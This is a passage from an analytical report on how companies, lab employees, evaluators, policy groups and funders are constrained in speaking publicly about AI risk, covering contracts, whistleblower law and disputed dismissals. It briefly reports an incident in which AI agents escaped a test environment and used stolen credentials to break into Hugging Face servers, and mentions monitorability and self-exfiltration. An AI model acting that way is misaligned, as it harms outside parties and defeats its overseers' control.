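# Who can speak plainly about AI risk: reputation limits on companies, policy groups and independent researchers

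## Who speaks publicly about AI risk, and what limits them

Many people who build or study advanced artificial intelligence (AI) believe it could cause a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction. The usual worry is loss of control, in which developers build systems that are more capable than people and pursue aims nobody intended, and nobody can stop them. Governments, investors and voters have to decide how seriously to take this risk, and most of them depend on what a fairly small number of informed people will say publicly. Those people work for very different employers, which affects what they can say.

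Suppose three people each think there is a one in five chance that AI will kill everyone within twenty years. A spokesman for an AI company tells a reporter that the company takes the long-term risks of its technology seriously and invests heavily in safety. An analyst at a Washington policy institute tells a Senate aide that the most capable systems raise national security concerns and that Congress should require testing. A researcher who works alone writes on a blog that there is a one in five chance that AI kills everyone, and that the companies should stop. None of them has said anything false, but only the blog's readers learn the estimate, and they learn it from someone who has probably never seen an unreleased model. The Senate aide doesn't hear the estimate but does get a proposal that could go into a bill.

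Candor means saying in public what one believes in private, as strongly as one believes it. The blogger was candid, while the spokesman and the analyst left out how strongly they held their beliefs. Someone who privately puts the risk at one in a thousand and says so is as candid as someone who is alarmed and says so, though either could be wrong.

### The speakers

Frontier labs are the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They hold most of the direct evidence about AI risk. In June 2024, thirteen current and former lab employees wrote in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) that AI companies knew a great deal about their systems and safeguards that outsiders did not, and had no duty to share any of it with civil society. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously.

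A lab's employees do not always agree with what the lab says about AI risk. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside and around the two companies. According to these sources, many employees no longer believed that the newest internal models could be safe to release, and some insiders wanted the companies to stop training new ones. Employees also complained that executives had lost touch with the severity of the risks. OpenAI's spokesperson answered that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic's pointed to delays in training a recent model to allow for more security. The reporting establishes that such views exist in the labs, but not how common they are, because the sources were not a representative sample.

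Third-party evaluators are outside organizations that test a lab's models or practices using access the lab grants. The best known is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. One of Anthropic's conditions for independence is that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate. But evaluators can do little without access, which gives them a reason to avoid antagonizing the lab.

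Policy groups try to influence laws and officials, so they need continued access to people in government. Many therefore practice message discipline, which means keeping all public statements to an agreed and acceptable line. What is acceptable depends on the Overton window, the range of political positions a person can take without being dismissed as extreme. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI since about 2003, saw this window shift in 2023. That year, its chief executive attended a US Senate forum that Senator Chuck Schumer opened by asking the guests for their probability of a doomsday scenario. MIRI said in its strategy update for 2024 that it would not have predicted this level of interest.

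Funders (foundations and rich donors) rarely get press coverage, but their grantees can guess which statements would embarrass their funders. Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, test models and advise ministers. Their staff are public servants, so they cannot easily contradict the current government.

Campaign groups organize members and protests. In July 2026 demonstrators held a "Stop the AI Race" march in San Francisco. Huo (2026), in *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*, heard a similar complaint from researchers, who thought the leading companies were racing while safety fell behind. Campaigners are much freer to sound alarmed than reassured, because a group whose members joined out of fear may not survive if its leaders decide the danger is small.

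Independent researchers include academics, bloggers and people living on small grants. They have the fewest people to ask before they publish, but they mostly work from what others have chosen to release.

| Speaker | Knows at first hand | Can lose by speaking |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab | Unreleased models, safeguards, incidents, plans | Customers, investors, legal position, its lead over rivals |
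| Lab employee | Own part of that work; internal arguments | Job, shares, future employment, friends |
| Third-party evaluator | Whatever the lab lets it test and read | Access to the next model |
| Policy group | What officials want and will accept | Meetings, grants, a name for moderation |
| Funder | Applicants' plans and private reports | Its own standing, and that of everyone it funds |
| Government institute | Its own tests; some confidential material | Political support, budget, the labs' cooperation |
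| Campaign group | Its members and the public mood | Members and donors, above all if it softens |
| Independent researcher | Own experiments and published work | Invitations, informal tips, future jobs |

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by declining to sign a promise not to disparage the company, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers.

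An organization is reputation-constrained if stating some of its views would lose it money, access, staff or legal standing, and unconstrained if its funding, access and purpose would survive stating unpopular views. Constraint is a matter of degree, and no organization is wholly free of it. MIRI comes closer than most because of its financial reserves, which it expected to total $16 million at the end of 2024, enough for just over two years of work (MIRI, 2024). Its status as a tax-exempt charity still somewhat limits its policy work, so it relies on groups with other legal structures for some of the advocacy.

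### Four kinds of guarded speech

People who hold back do so in different ways, and a listener loses something different each time.

Some people keep their views on AI risk to themselves, sometimes because a contract restricts them. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, reported that Google DeepMind employees in London were growing frustrated with legally binding limits on what they could say. Often the reason is only habit or embarrassment. In its *2024 Communications Strategy*, MIRI claimed that many people who had long known about extinction risk from AI had discussed it only with other insiders, or not at all. Talking to a journalist anonymously falls between silence and speaking publicly, because the public hears the view but cannot tell how much the person knows or ask them questions.

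**Softened wording** means stating a view at less than its real strength. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that covered, among other things, how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares its wording with that of a private version that METR had read. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

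This is a mild case because the public sentence matched the company's best guess, but it left out important doubts. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

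**Deliberate ambiguity** means choosing words that different audiences can interpret differently. When Mills asked Anthropic about its unreleased models, the spokesperson's reply included the words "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". A worried reader can take that as a promise, and a shareholder can take it as an option the company may never use. Critics can easily allege that someone at Anthropic intended both readings, but outsiders can't know, because an honest speaker who had not yet decided would also say "may".

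**Selective disclosure** means publishing part of what one knows and withholding the rest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out under an agreement that let Anthropic redact any non-public information but left METR free to share its top-level conclusions about risk. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The agreement also let METR disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing and roughly where. Without that right, METR might have published the same conclusions, and readers could have mistaken the visible evidence for all of it.

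The response to that assessment is a real case similar to the invented example. Zvi Mowshowitz writes a newsletter under his own name. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reported METR's central finding that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. He wrote that "we are running out of time" and that AI soon improving itself without human help would be "likely to cause everyone to die", though he allowed that the estimates might be wrong. Anthropic had the most evidence and was the least blunt. METR had less evidence and was blunter, and Mowshowitz, who had only what METR could publish, was the bluntest. This doesn't mean that Anthropic and METR were hiding equal alarm, since Mowshowitz may simply be more pessimistic than they are. A difference in tone shows that someone is guarded only if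 the speakers privately believe the same thing, which outsiders can rarely check.

### What guarded speech is not

To lie is to assert something one believes to be false so that others will believe it. A person can also mislead without saying anything false, by being silent, soft, ambiguous or selective. Wording that is softened too far becomes a lie. For example, a spokesman who thinks the risk is one in five and calls it negligible has lied. But guarded speakers mostly avoid lying, so it would be inaccurate to treat them all as liars. This also makes it hard for listeners to tell when they are being misled, because checking each sentence on its own won't reveal it.

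Keeping hazardous technical detail secret is also not guarded speech in the sense that matters here. Instructions for making a pathogen or bypassing a model's safeguards give a malicious reader new means to do harm, while an opinion about how dangerous a model is does not. A useful test is whether the withheld item would mainly help someone do damage or mainly change the public's estimate of the danger.

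Anthropic says it withholds some safety information because it could help malicious actors, and some because it is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. The METR redactions could fit both reasons, since facts that help a rival lab move faster are trade secrets and, if racing is itself dangerous, also hazardous. An outsider cannot tell which reason led to the redactions. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) objects that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on judgment that others cannot inspect. She published the essay with a disclaimer that its views were not her employer's, a common way for people to speak more freely than their organizations do.

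Outspoken groups also keep secrets. In *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*, Howe said that some of the team's work depended on discretion or timing, and held back news of at least one large project. People can be candid about what they believe without publishing everything they are working on.

### The two questions

Does the field of AI safety gain when some speakers stay free to state unpopular views? And what is lost when none are?

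These limits most obviously reduce what outsiders can learn. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 specialists between March 2023 and February 2024, partly because many of their opinions existed only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversation. Afterwards, he thought the field was more divided than an outsider would infer.

The other loss is common knowledge, a state in which everyone knows a thing, knows that the others know it, and so on. Ten engineers may each think a model is unsafe and suspect that the other nine agree, yet none will object alone. If someone says in front of all ten that the model is unsafe, each knows that the others heard it, and they can act together even though they have learned nothing new about the model.

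But some people worry that blunt speakers put others off and make it harder for those who negotiate to succeed. Four of McLean's 17 interviewees thought that some people in AI safety pushed views that were too extreme or too weird. Another interviewee, the researcher David Krueger, thought the field was too scared of phrases like "AI might take over". Nobody from MIRI was available for an interview, and McLean warned against treating the interviewees as representative. Still, the interviews show that people who share the basic concern disagree about how to voice it.

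This report tests a proposal from MIRI, which wrote in May 2024 that there was "a void at the candid end of the communication spectrum" and that it was well placed to fill it. MIRI claimed that many people at more pragmatic organizations agreed with it in private but watered down their views in public.

That view combines three claims: that few people were speaking bluntly about AI risk, that many more privately held the blunt view, and that saying it aloud would help. The first is already out of date, as more people speak bluntly now than in 2024, including some who still work for the labs. In September 2026 Anthropic's alignment lead wrote publicly that development was quickly becoming too fast for the company to keep safe. The same month, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, declaring that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (Gold, Goillandeau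 and Goldman, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*).

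## What employees of AI companies can say

Coxon resigned when giving the warning, but others have said similar things while keeping their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, posted in support of Coxon that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Two days before Coxon's announcement, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing forward at all costs seemed absurd given the stakes. Both posts appear in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

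A senior employee can publish an alarming estimate without resigning first. Employees are much less free to give the evidence behind an estimate, criticize their own company, or discuss their work with outsiders.

### Contracts and shares

Lab employees normally sign a confidentiality agreement when they join. It covers what they learn at work, such as test results, incidents and the abilities of unreleased models, and employees who break it can be fired or sued. It does not usually cover opinions, so an engineer may be free to say that AI is dangerous but not to describe the test that persuaded her.

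A non-disparagement agreement is a promise not to criticize the company. It restricts more than a confidentiality agreement does, because it can cover opinions, true statements and facts that are already public.

Both kinds of agreement become more powerful when a company ties them to pay. Lab employees earn much of their pay in shares, which vest (become theirs) over several years. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, and those who refused risked losing shares that had already vested. The agreement also forbade signers to mention that it existed, so the public could not tell whether a silent former employee was content or bound by the contract.

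When Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, the law offered him little protection, but the company backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). In May 2024 OpenAI told former employees that it would not take back their vested shares, and it released most of them from their non-disparagement terms. Anthropic had put similar terms in some severance agreements, though it had not tied them to vested shares. In July 2024 it said it was removing those terms and would not enforce the old ones against anyone raising safety concerns.

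The "right to warn" letter of June 2024 came between these two announcements. Its thirteen signatories said that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and that ordinary whistleblower law did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop using agreements that bar criticism over risk, and to stop withholding vested pay to punish it. They also asked for an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization, and for a culture that tolerated open criticism. Their boldest request was that companies not retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risk after other routes have failed. Companies would find this hard to grant because the employee would decide when the other routes had failed.

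The companies' changes mostly affect people who leave. Current employees can still lose their unvested shares if the company dismisses them, and those shares can be worth more than several years' salary.

### Review of papers and permission to talk to the press

Researchers at AI companies need approval before they publish. Reviewers look for trade secrets and dangerous details, but they can also consider how a finding will make the company look. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on people at OpenAI who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most tasks. He said the communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish.

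Miles Brundage, who led a team preparing for AGI, left OpenAI in October 2024 after more than six years. Fortune (2024) reported that he wrote that OpenAI's rules on what he could publish had steadily tightened. He also hoped people would believe his warnings more readily once he worked for a nonprofit, because listeners often dismiss such claims from industry as hype. If Brundage was right, people are less likely to believe a lab employee's warnings even when nothing inside the company prevents the employee from speaking.

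The complaint extends beyond research on catastrophe. Tom Cunningham, an economist, told colleagues in a farewell message that OpenAI's economic research team was turning into "a de facto advocacy arm". OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, dismissed such claims in an internal memo, according to Windows Central, which relayed a WIRED report. Kokotajlo, Brundage and Cunningham had all decided to leave, so they were probably more dissatisfied than their colleagues. Outsiders cannot check their complaints against the drafts that reviewers stopped or changed, because companies do not publish those drafts.

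Employees usually need permission to talk to journalists, too. In an online discussion in September 2025, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind described how this probably works at large companies in general. A company lets employees give interviews if it trusts them not to say anything that could become a damaging headline, and it stops giving permission to those who cause trouble. Communications departments often demand the right to edit a podcast, and hosts agree because they want to interview other people at the company.

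Researchers adapt to this, for example by using jargon. The DeepMind researcher mentioned that "self exfiltration" is harder to turn into a headline than "escape the data center". The researcher considered all this normal for a large company and worth accepting, because interviews were a small part of the job, but regretted that people might draw wrong conclusions from a recent podcast interview if they took it as a full statement of the researcher's views. A company that works this way seldom has to forbid an opinion, because employees who want to keep giving interviews leave out the riskiest ones.

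### Rules around a share offering

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), usually on Form S-1. Anthropic filed one in 2026. Filing affects speech in two opposite ways.

First, securities law restricts promotion. From the time a company starts preparing a share offering until shortly after the sale, it must avoid publicity outside the official documents that could stir up demand for the shares. The law still allows ordinary factual announcements during this "quiet period", but companies often tell employees to clear interviews and posts with the legal department. Warnings about AI can be hard to clear because they can also sound like promotion. If an employee warns that the next model may automate most research, an investor could read that as a forecast of enormous profits.

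Second, the company must disclose material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. Investors can sue over a false statement or a misleading omission in the registration statement, and directors and the officers who sign it can be personally liable. This gives the company a strong reason to describe its risks specifically, even if it would rather be vague.

In its amended S-1 of November 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. This statement is plainer than the August risk report, in which Anthropic said that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two. Securities rules may not explain the difference, since METR had reviewed the August report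 and Anthropic's own policy obliged it to keep checking the threshold.

An S-1 is a poor substitute for candor. Companies list every risk that could later lead to a lawsuit, from earthquakes to the loss of a key customer, and rarely attach probabilities. A reader can learn that a company considers catastrophe possible, but not whether its executives privately put the chance at one in five or one in a thousand.

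### Fear of dismissal

Employees also hold back when no rule requires it. In the September 2025 discussion, a former OpenAI researcher recalled "a vague miasma of fear" around talking publicly, and said that in hindsight there was often nothing concrete to be afraid of. For a time the researcher hardly cared about staying at OpenAI, but still feared angering people enough to be fired.

Employers in California can generally dismiss staff without giving a reason, as long as the real reason is legal, so outsiders have to guess what it was. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections had nothing to do with the firing. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove retaliation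 in such a case, and that her former colleagues will decide for themselves why she was fired.

In an earlier case, OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, mainly for an alleged leak. By his account, which Mowshowitz relays in *OpenAI #8*, the alleged leak was a brainstorming document he had shared with outside researchers six months earlier. He also said the company told him that it was firing him instead of warning him because of a memo he had written about security.

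### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

The most disputed case began with an accident in July 2026, when a large group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

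Around October 1, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during the investigation. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and studied whether people can monitor AI models by reading the models' written reasoning. Jasmine Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She also coined the term "pacing", which a petition signed by 394 OpenAI employees popularized.

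OpenAI first said that the three safety researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). On October 8 the researchers published a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. OpenAI replied the next day that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*).

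OpenAI called this a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It also said it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust".

The researchers gave a separate explanation for each dismissal, in their own posts and in the joint letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

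- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, in a meeting and not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to the letter, the investigation had no precedent, OpenAI was still developing its policies as it went along, and Korbak made every effort to follow them as they then stood.
- Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. The letter describes him discussing this work with board members and top executives, checking with his managers, and removing sensitive details before he shared anything. He believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.
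- Wang said that OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting, she said, and its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

All three denied leaking to The Information, which had reported on September 1 that OpenAI's newest model might be harder to monitor. They said the article had damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They had also heard rumors about a shared board-level memo, which OpenAI had never raised with them.

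The two accounts are partly compatible, because Korbak could have broken a written policy by doing what everyone on the investigation had been doing for weeks. OpenAI also has a legitimate interest in controlling sensitive information, and a company that stops trusting its safety staff will probably share less with them. But OpenAI has not said publicly which rules the three broke. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face incident, which is hard to reconcile with what Korbak says he heard. Outsiders don't know what information went to whom. They also don't know whether other employees did the same things and kept their jobs, which would be the best evidence for or against retaliation.

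Neither side has said that any of the three lost a job for publishing an opinion about AI risk. The case is about contact with outside experts, and its effect on other employees depends on what they believe happened. Korbak and colleagues wrote that if conduct that was normal last month is now grounds for dismissal, everyone at OpenAI has to guess what is allowed. They asked the company to set out how staff may work with outside safety organizations, and to keep its promise to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's.

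*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) argues that the firings showed the danger of self-policing, though Koch helps AI whistleblowers and so is not neutral. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on October 31 twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers. By early December the White House had given the developers of the most capable models until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Employees at every large lab will then need to know what they may tell an auditor.

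### Should worried employees publicly favor a ban?

Some people think lab employees should say much more than they do, whatever the consequences. In *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, Ishual and Bagiński (2025) addressed people who joined a lab to make AI safer but privately think the race between labs is unacceptably dangerous. They argued that these employees should publicly support a ban on building the most dangerous systems, at least until someone knows how to build them safely. An employee could describe a ban as plan A and their job at the lab as plan B, in case plan A fails.

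This position is consistent. During the Cold War the United States kept building nuclear weapons while signaling support for mutual reductions, and Ishual and Bagiński want lab employees to do something similar. They suggest that an employee can do this and still be loyal to the lab, by promising to compete until the outside world stops all the labs at once.

Their main reason is the need for common knowledge. They compare the situation to a stag hunt, a game theory problem in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but each can catch a rabbit alone. A hunter who doubts the others will cooperate goes after the rabbit, even if everyone would prefer the stag. Similarly, many employees might prefer a ban but keep racing because nobody has said so aloud. Ishual later added that every silence slightly strengthens society's belief that the danger is not real.

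Ishual and Bagiński also argue that a lab job gradually narrows what its holder is willing to do, until someone who joined to change the company is content to be one of its better employees. Outsiders, they add, cannot tell a silent employee with good intentions from one who likes the salary. People would believe a public statement because someone insincere would not accept the consequences of making one. They therefore asked their community to praise employees who speak out and to be deeply skeptical of those who join a lab and stay quiet.

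Several lab employees replied in the discussion that followed, and some agreed openly. An OpenAI researcher wrote that racing to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to keep it from killing everyone "seems really bad", and wished that people could coordinate not to do it. An employee who works on making Anthropic's models more capable called humanity's approach to AI incredibly reckless. This employee was about 70% confident that a global moratorium lasting decades would be better than the status quo, and said that expressing such views inside Anthropic brought little social penalty, though other labs might differ.

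Others disagreed about the substance. One OpenAI employee thought the chance of superintelligence killing or disempowering humanity in the next few decades was tiny. This person opposed a pause because it would deprive people of AI's benefits and let computing power build up, ready for use when the pause ended. But the same person would happily support a preemptive ban on dangerous superintelligence. A colleague opposed both a ban and a pause but defended the right of other employees to call for them.

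The DeepMind researcher who had described the rules for interviews made the fullest case for restraint. The researcher thought that a ban was not politically achievable and that a public call for one would either go unnoticed or annoy people inside the company. The researcher did not expect the company to fire anyone for making such a call, but worried that senior managers would come to see safety researchers as radical troublemakers and stop listening when it mattered. The researcher suggested that anyone who wanted to change opinion inside a lab would do better to circulate a memo there. The researcher also asked readers not to infer corruption from silence too quickly, because "disagreement is also a plausible hypothesis".

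A critic from outside the labs replied that officials see a big difference between "there's lots of risk" and a plea to shut down every lab, including the speaker's own. The critic said several elected officials had noticed that nobody at the labs was making that plea. Even if a ban was unlikely, the critic wanted researchers to mention it in passing whenever they appeared on a podcast, because decision-makers who understood the danger would act somewhat more sensibly in many other ways.

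The DeepMind researcher's point about disagreement is a serious problem for Ishual and Bagiński's proposal, because silence is weak evidence of hidden support for a ban when some employees who speak freely oppose one. As one commenter predicted, shaming quiet employees might also lead some to endorse a ban they did not believe in, which would be another failure of candor. But the replies weaken the case for silence, since people from OpenAI and Anthropic stated strong views under their own or recognizable names and reported no punishment. They may not be typical, because those with the most to fear had good reason not to reply.

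### What whistleblower law protects

Whistleblower laws forbid employers from punishing people for reporting certain things to certain recipients. They were mostly written to cover fraud and other crimes, so they cover AI risk imperfectly. California has gone furthest in the United States with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026.

| Law | Who has protection | What they can report | To whom |
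|---|---|---|---|
| California's general law | Employees | Violations of law, including of SB 53 | Government, managers, internal investigators |
| SB 53's rule on danger | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, internal investigators |
| Federal bill (August 2026) | AI employees, and in one version contractors | Violations of law; a substantial and specific danger to public health, safety or national security | Government or the company |
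| EU whistleblower directive | Workers, contractors and some people connected to them | Breaches of EU law in listed areas, including the AI Act | The company or authorities; the public in limited cases |

SB 53's employment section, as FindLaw reproduces it, forbids contracts that prevent these reports. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. The rule on proof helps employees most. An employee has to show that a protected report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the employee anyway. This rule would matter in a dispute like the one over the executive fired in January, if she had made a report that the law covers.

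The definition of danger is narrow. Under the statutory wording in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, a catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, while New York protects people who report significant harm to even one person.

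It is also unclear which employees count as responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents under SB 53. LawAI thinks the phrase could cover most people whose work relates to safety, or only a small team, and that a court may have to decide. The law doesn't protect contractors or outside evaluators. Early drafts were broader, and San Francisco Public Press found that the final text left out many job roles and circumstances. The state labor commissioner can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, but the employee can also sue for damages.

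Even a legally protected report of a risk may not lead to any action. California's attorney general has no clear mandate to act when a company has broken no law, and LawAI found no federal authority with established jurisdiction over such risks. That could change if Congress passes one of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues described in December 2026. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

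SB 53 bars large AI developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. An employee who reasonably believes that the company has broken this rule can report it to the authorities with legal protection, which LawAI calls a first. The law does not give the employee a right to correct the statement in public.

Ganz and Koch observed in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that the law places more moral responsibility on employees than on companies, because employees must say what the risks are. They have to judge whether an uncertain danger is large enough and of the right type, and they bear the consequences if a court disagrees.

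The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would set a lower threshold, protecting reports of a "substantial and specific" danger with no minimum number of deaths. Federal employees have worked under that standard for decades, and courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe. Sayidali and colleagues note that it is unclear whether existing law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had foreseen the escape in the Hugging Face incident and warned a government body. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defense bill. The amendment was still pending in August.

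The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the EU's AI Office runs a channel for anonymous reports. The directive sometimes protects people who go public, for example when authorities have failed to act on a report or the public is in imminent danger. But it concerns breaches of law, so it does not cover an employee's concern that a lawful training run is reckless.

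These laws protect some statements by employees far better than others. An employee who tells California's attorney general that the company hid a serious incident has strong protection. A member of the safety team who tells the same office that a particular model could escape control and kill hundreds probably does too. Korbak's conversations with METR are a harder case, because METR is neither a government authority nor part of OpenAI. Hubinger's estimate that AI has more than a 10% chance of killing everyone falls outside SB 53, because it is an opinion addressed to the public and identifies no specific danger from a particular company's activities. An employee who voices such an opinion depends mostly on the employer's tolerance. California separately bars employers from controlling their employees' political activities, which might cover campaigning for a ban.

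## What policy groups, funders, evaluators and independent researchers can say

People outside the labs do not need an AI company's permission to speak, but most of them depend on somebody with a reputation or a business to protect. Limits on what one organization can say therefore also restrict others that never agreed to them. Often nobody states these limits, and people guess what the organization they depend on would dislike.

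### Donors and foundations

Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, has long been one of the largest funders of AI safety work. It gives mostly on the recommendation of Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, whose staff find and assess applicants. In 2024 Good Ventures decided to stop funding a handful of smaller causes, which made up less than 5% of its annual grants, and, by default, to stop adding new ones.

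AI safety stayed on the list of areas to fund. Open Philanthropy did not publish a full list of the areas dropped, but readers of the announcement named the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates. Open Philanthropy's own example was research on whether digital minds could matter morally, a field its staff had hoped to enter. It apologized to the grantees who lost money and called heavy reliance on one funder "a structural risk". It also warned that its staff would be more constrained, because they would now set a higher bar for any grant that might take up much of Good Ventures' limited time.

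Moskovitz explained the decision in the online discussion that followed. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the forum LessWrong, had guessed that the donors were avoiding grants that hurt their public reputation or were "weird" in a way that harmed them. Moskovitz replied that this was basically right, and that such grants also harmed the wider movement. He took back his agreement when readers treated reputation as the whole reason. He wrote that public relations was "an unnecessarily narrow mental frame", because a disputed grant also used up energy, attention and political influence, which he had less of than money. He could not know every grantee, but he wrote, "I can't divorce myself from responsibility for them, reputationally or otherwise". He no longer wanted to answer for the community around LessWrong, even if supporting it seemed to do good on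 balance.

Moskovitz also declined to explain individual decisions because he expected critics to use the details against him. Applicants therefore had to work out for themselves what he would accept.

Habryka made a stronger claim in a later podcast interview, saying that Moskovitz became more concerned about reputation in 2023 or early 2024 and that from then on a project could get funding only if it was good and obviously unlikely to embarrass anyone. He said the low risk had to be obvious because Open Philanthropy's staff did not talk to Good Ventures enough to argue for exceptions.

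If Habryka is right, the limit grows as it passes from donor to staff to applicant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a donor would object to 2 projects out of 100. A grant officer who cannot ask the donor turns down the 10 that might cause an objection. Applicants who cannot ask the officer avoid the 20 that sound similar, and some stop discussing those subjects in public in case it counts against their next application. This can happen whenever people are unsure what their funders would object to and want to stay on good terms with them.

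Habryka has a stake in the dispute. Open Philanthropy had declined to fund some of his projects, including one meant to bring in other donors, and the 2024 changes meant it could no longer fund Lightcone. The podcast's hosts called the episode one-sided, and Open Philanthropy sent them a written response instead of a guest. But Moskovitz had conceded part of the point in the earlier discussion. Relying on Habryka's account of how Open Philanthropy's staff felt, he wrote that "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions". He said he had not intended this effect and would try to reduce it.

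A member of Open Philanthropy's AI governance team described the situation differently. Good Ventures had indicated that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy, but the boundaries were unclear, and Open Philanthropy regularly recommended such work to other donors. The staff member said a shortage of promising projects was holding the work back, and millions of dollars were available for anyone who had one. Habryka answered that few people start such projects when they expect the main funder to refuse. He estimated that about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced still came from Good Ventures. The staff member said the estimate was wrong, particularly for AI governance.

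The same staff member posted examples of Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees publicly criticizing frontier labs. Two of the people listed turned out not to have Open Philanthropy grants, but the other examples still show that its funding did not stop the people it funded from criticizing the labs.

In October 2025 Open Philanthropy updated the 2024 announcement to say that Good Ventures was now open to funding work on digital minds, and would consider a wider range of right-of-center AI policy and a few other small areas case by case. Open Philanthropy did not consider this a huge change, because it was by then working with more donors.

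The dispute is good evidence that a donor's discomfort can close off a subject, and that staff and applicants notice. It is much weaker evidence that Good Ventures made anyone understate the danger of AI, because it mostly dropped causes other than AI safety, and Moskovitz said he wanted to focus more on AI safety.

### Access to officials

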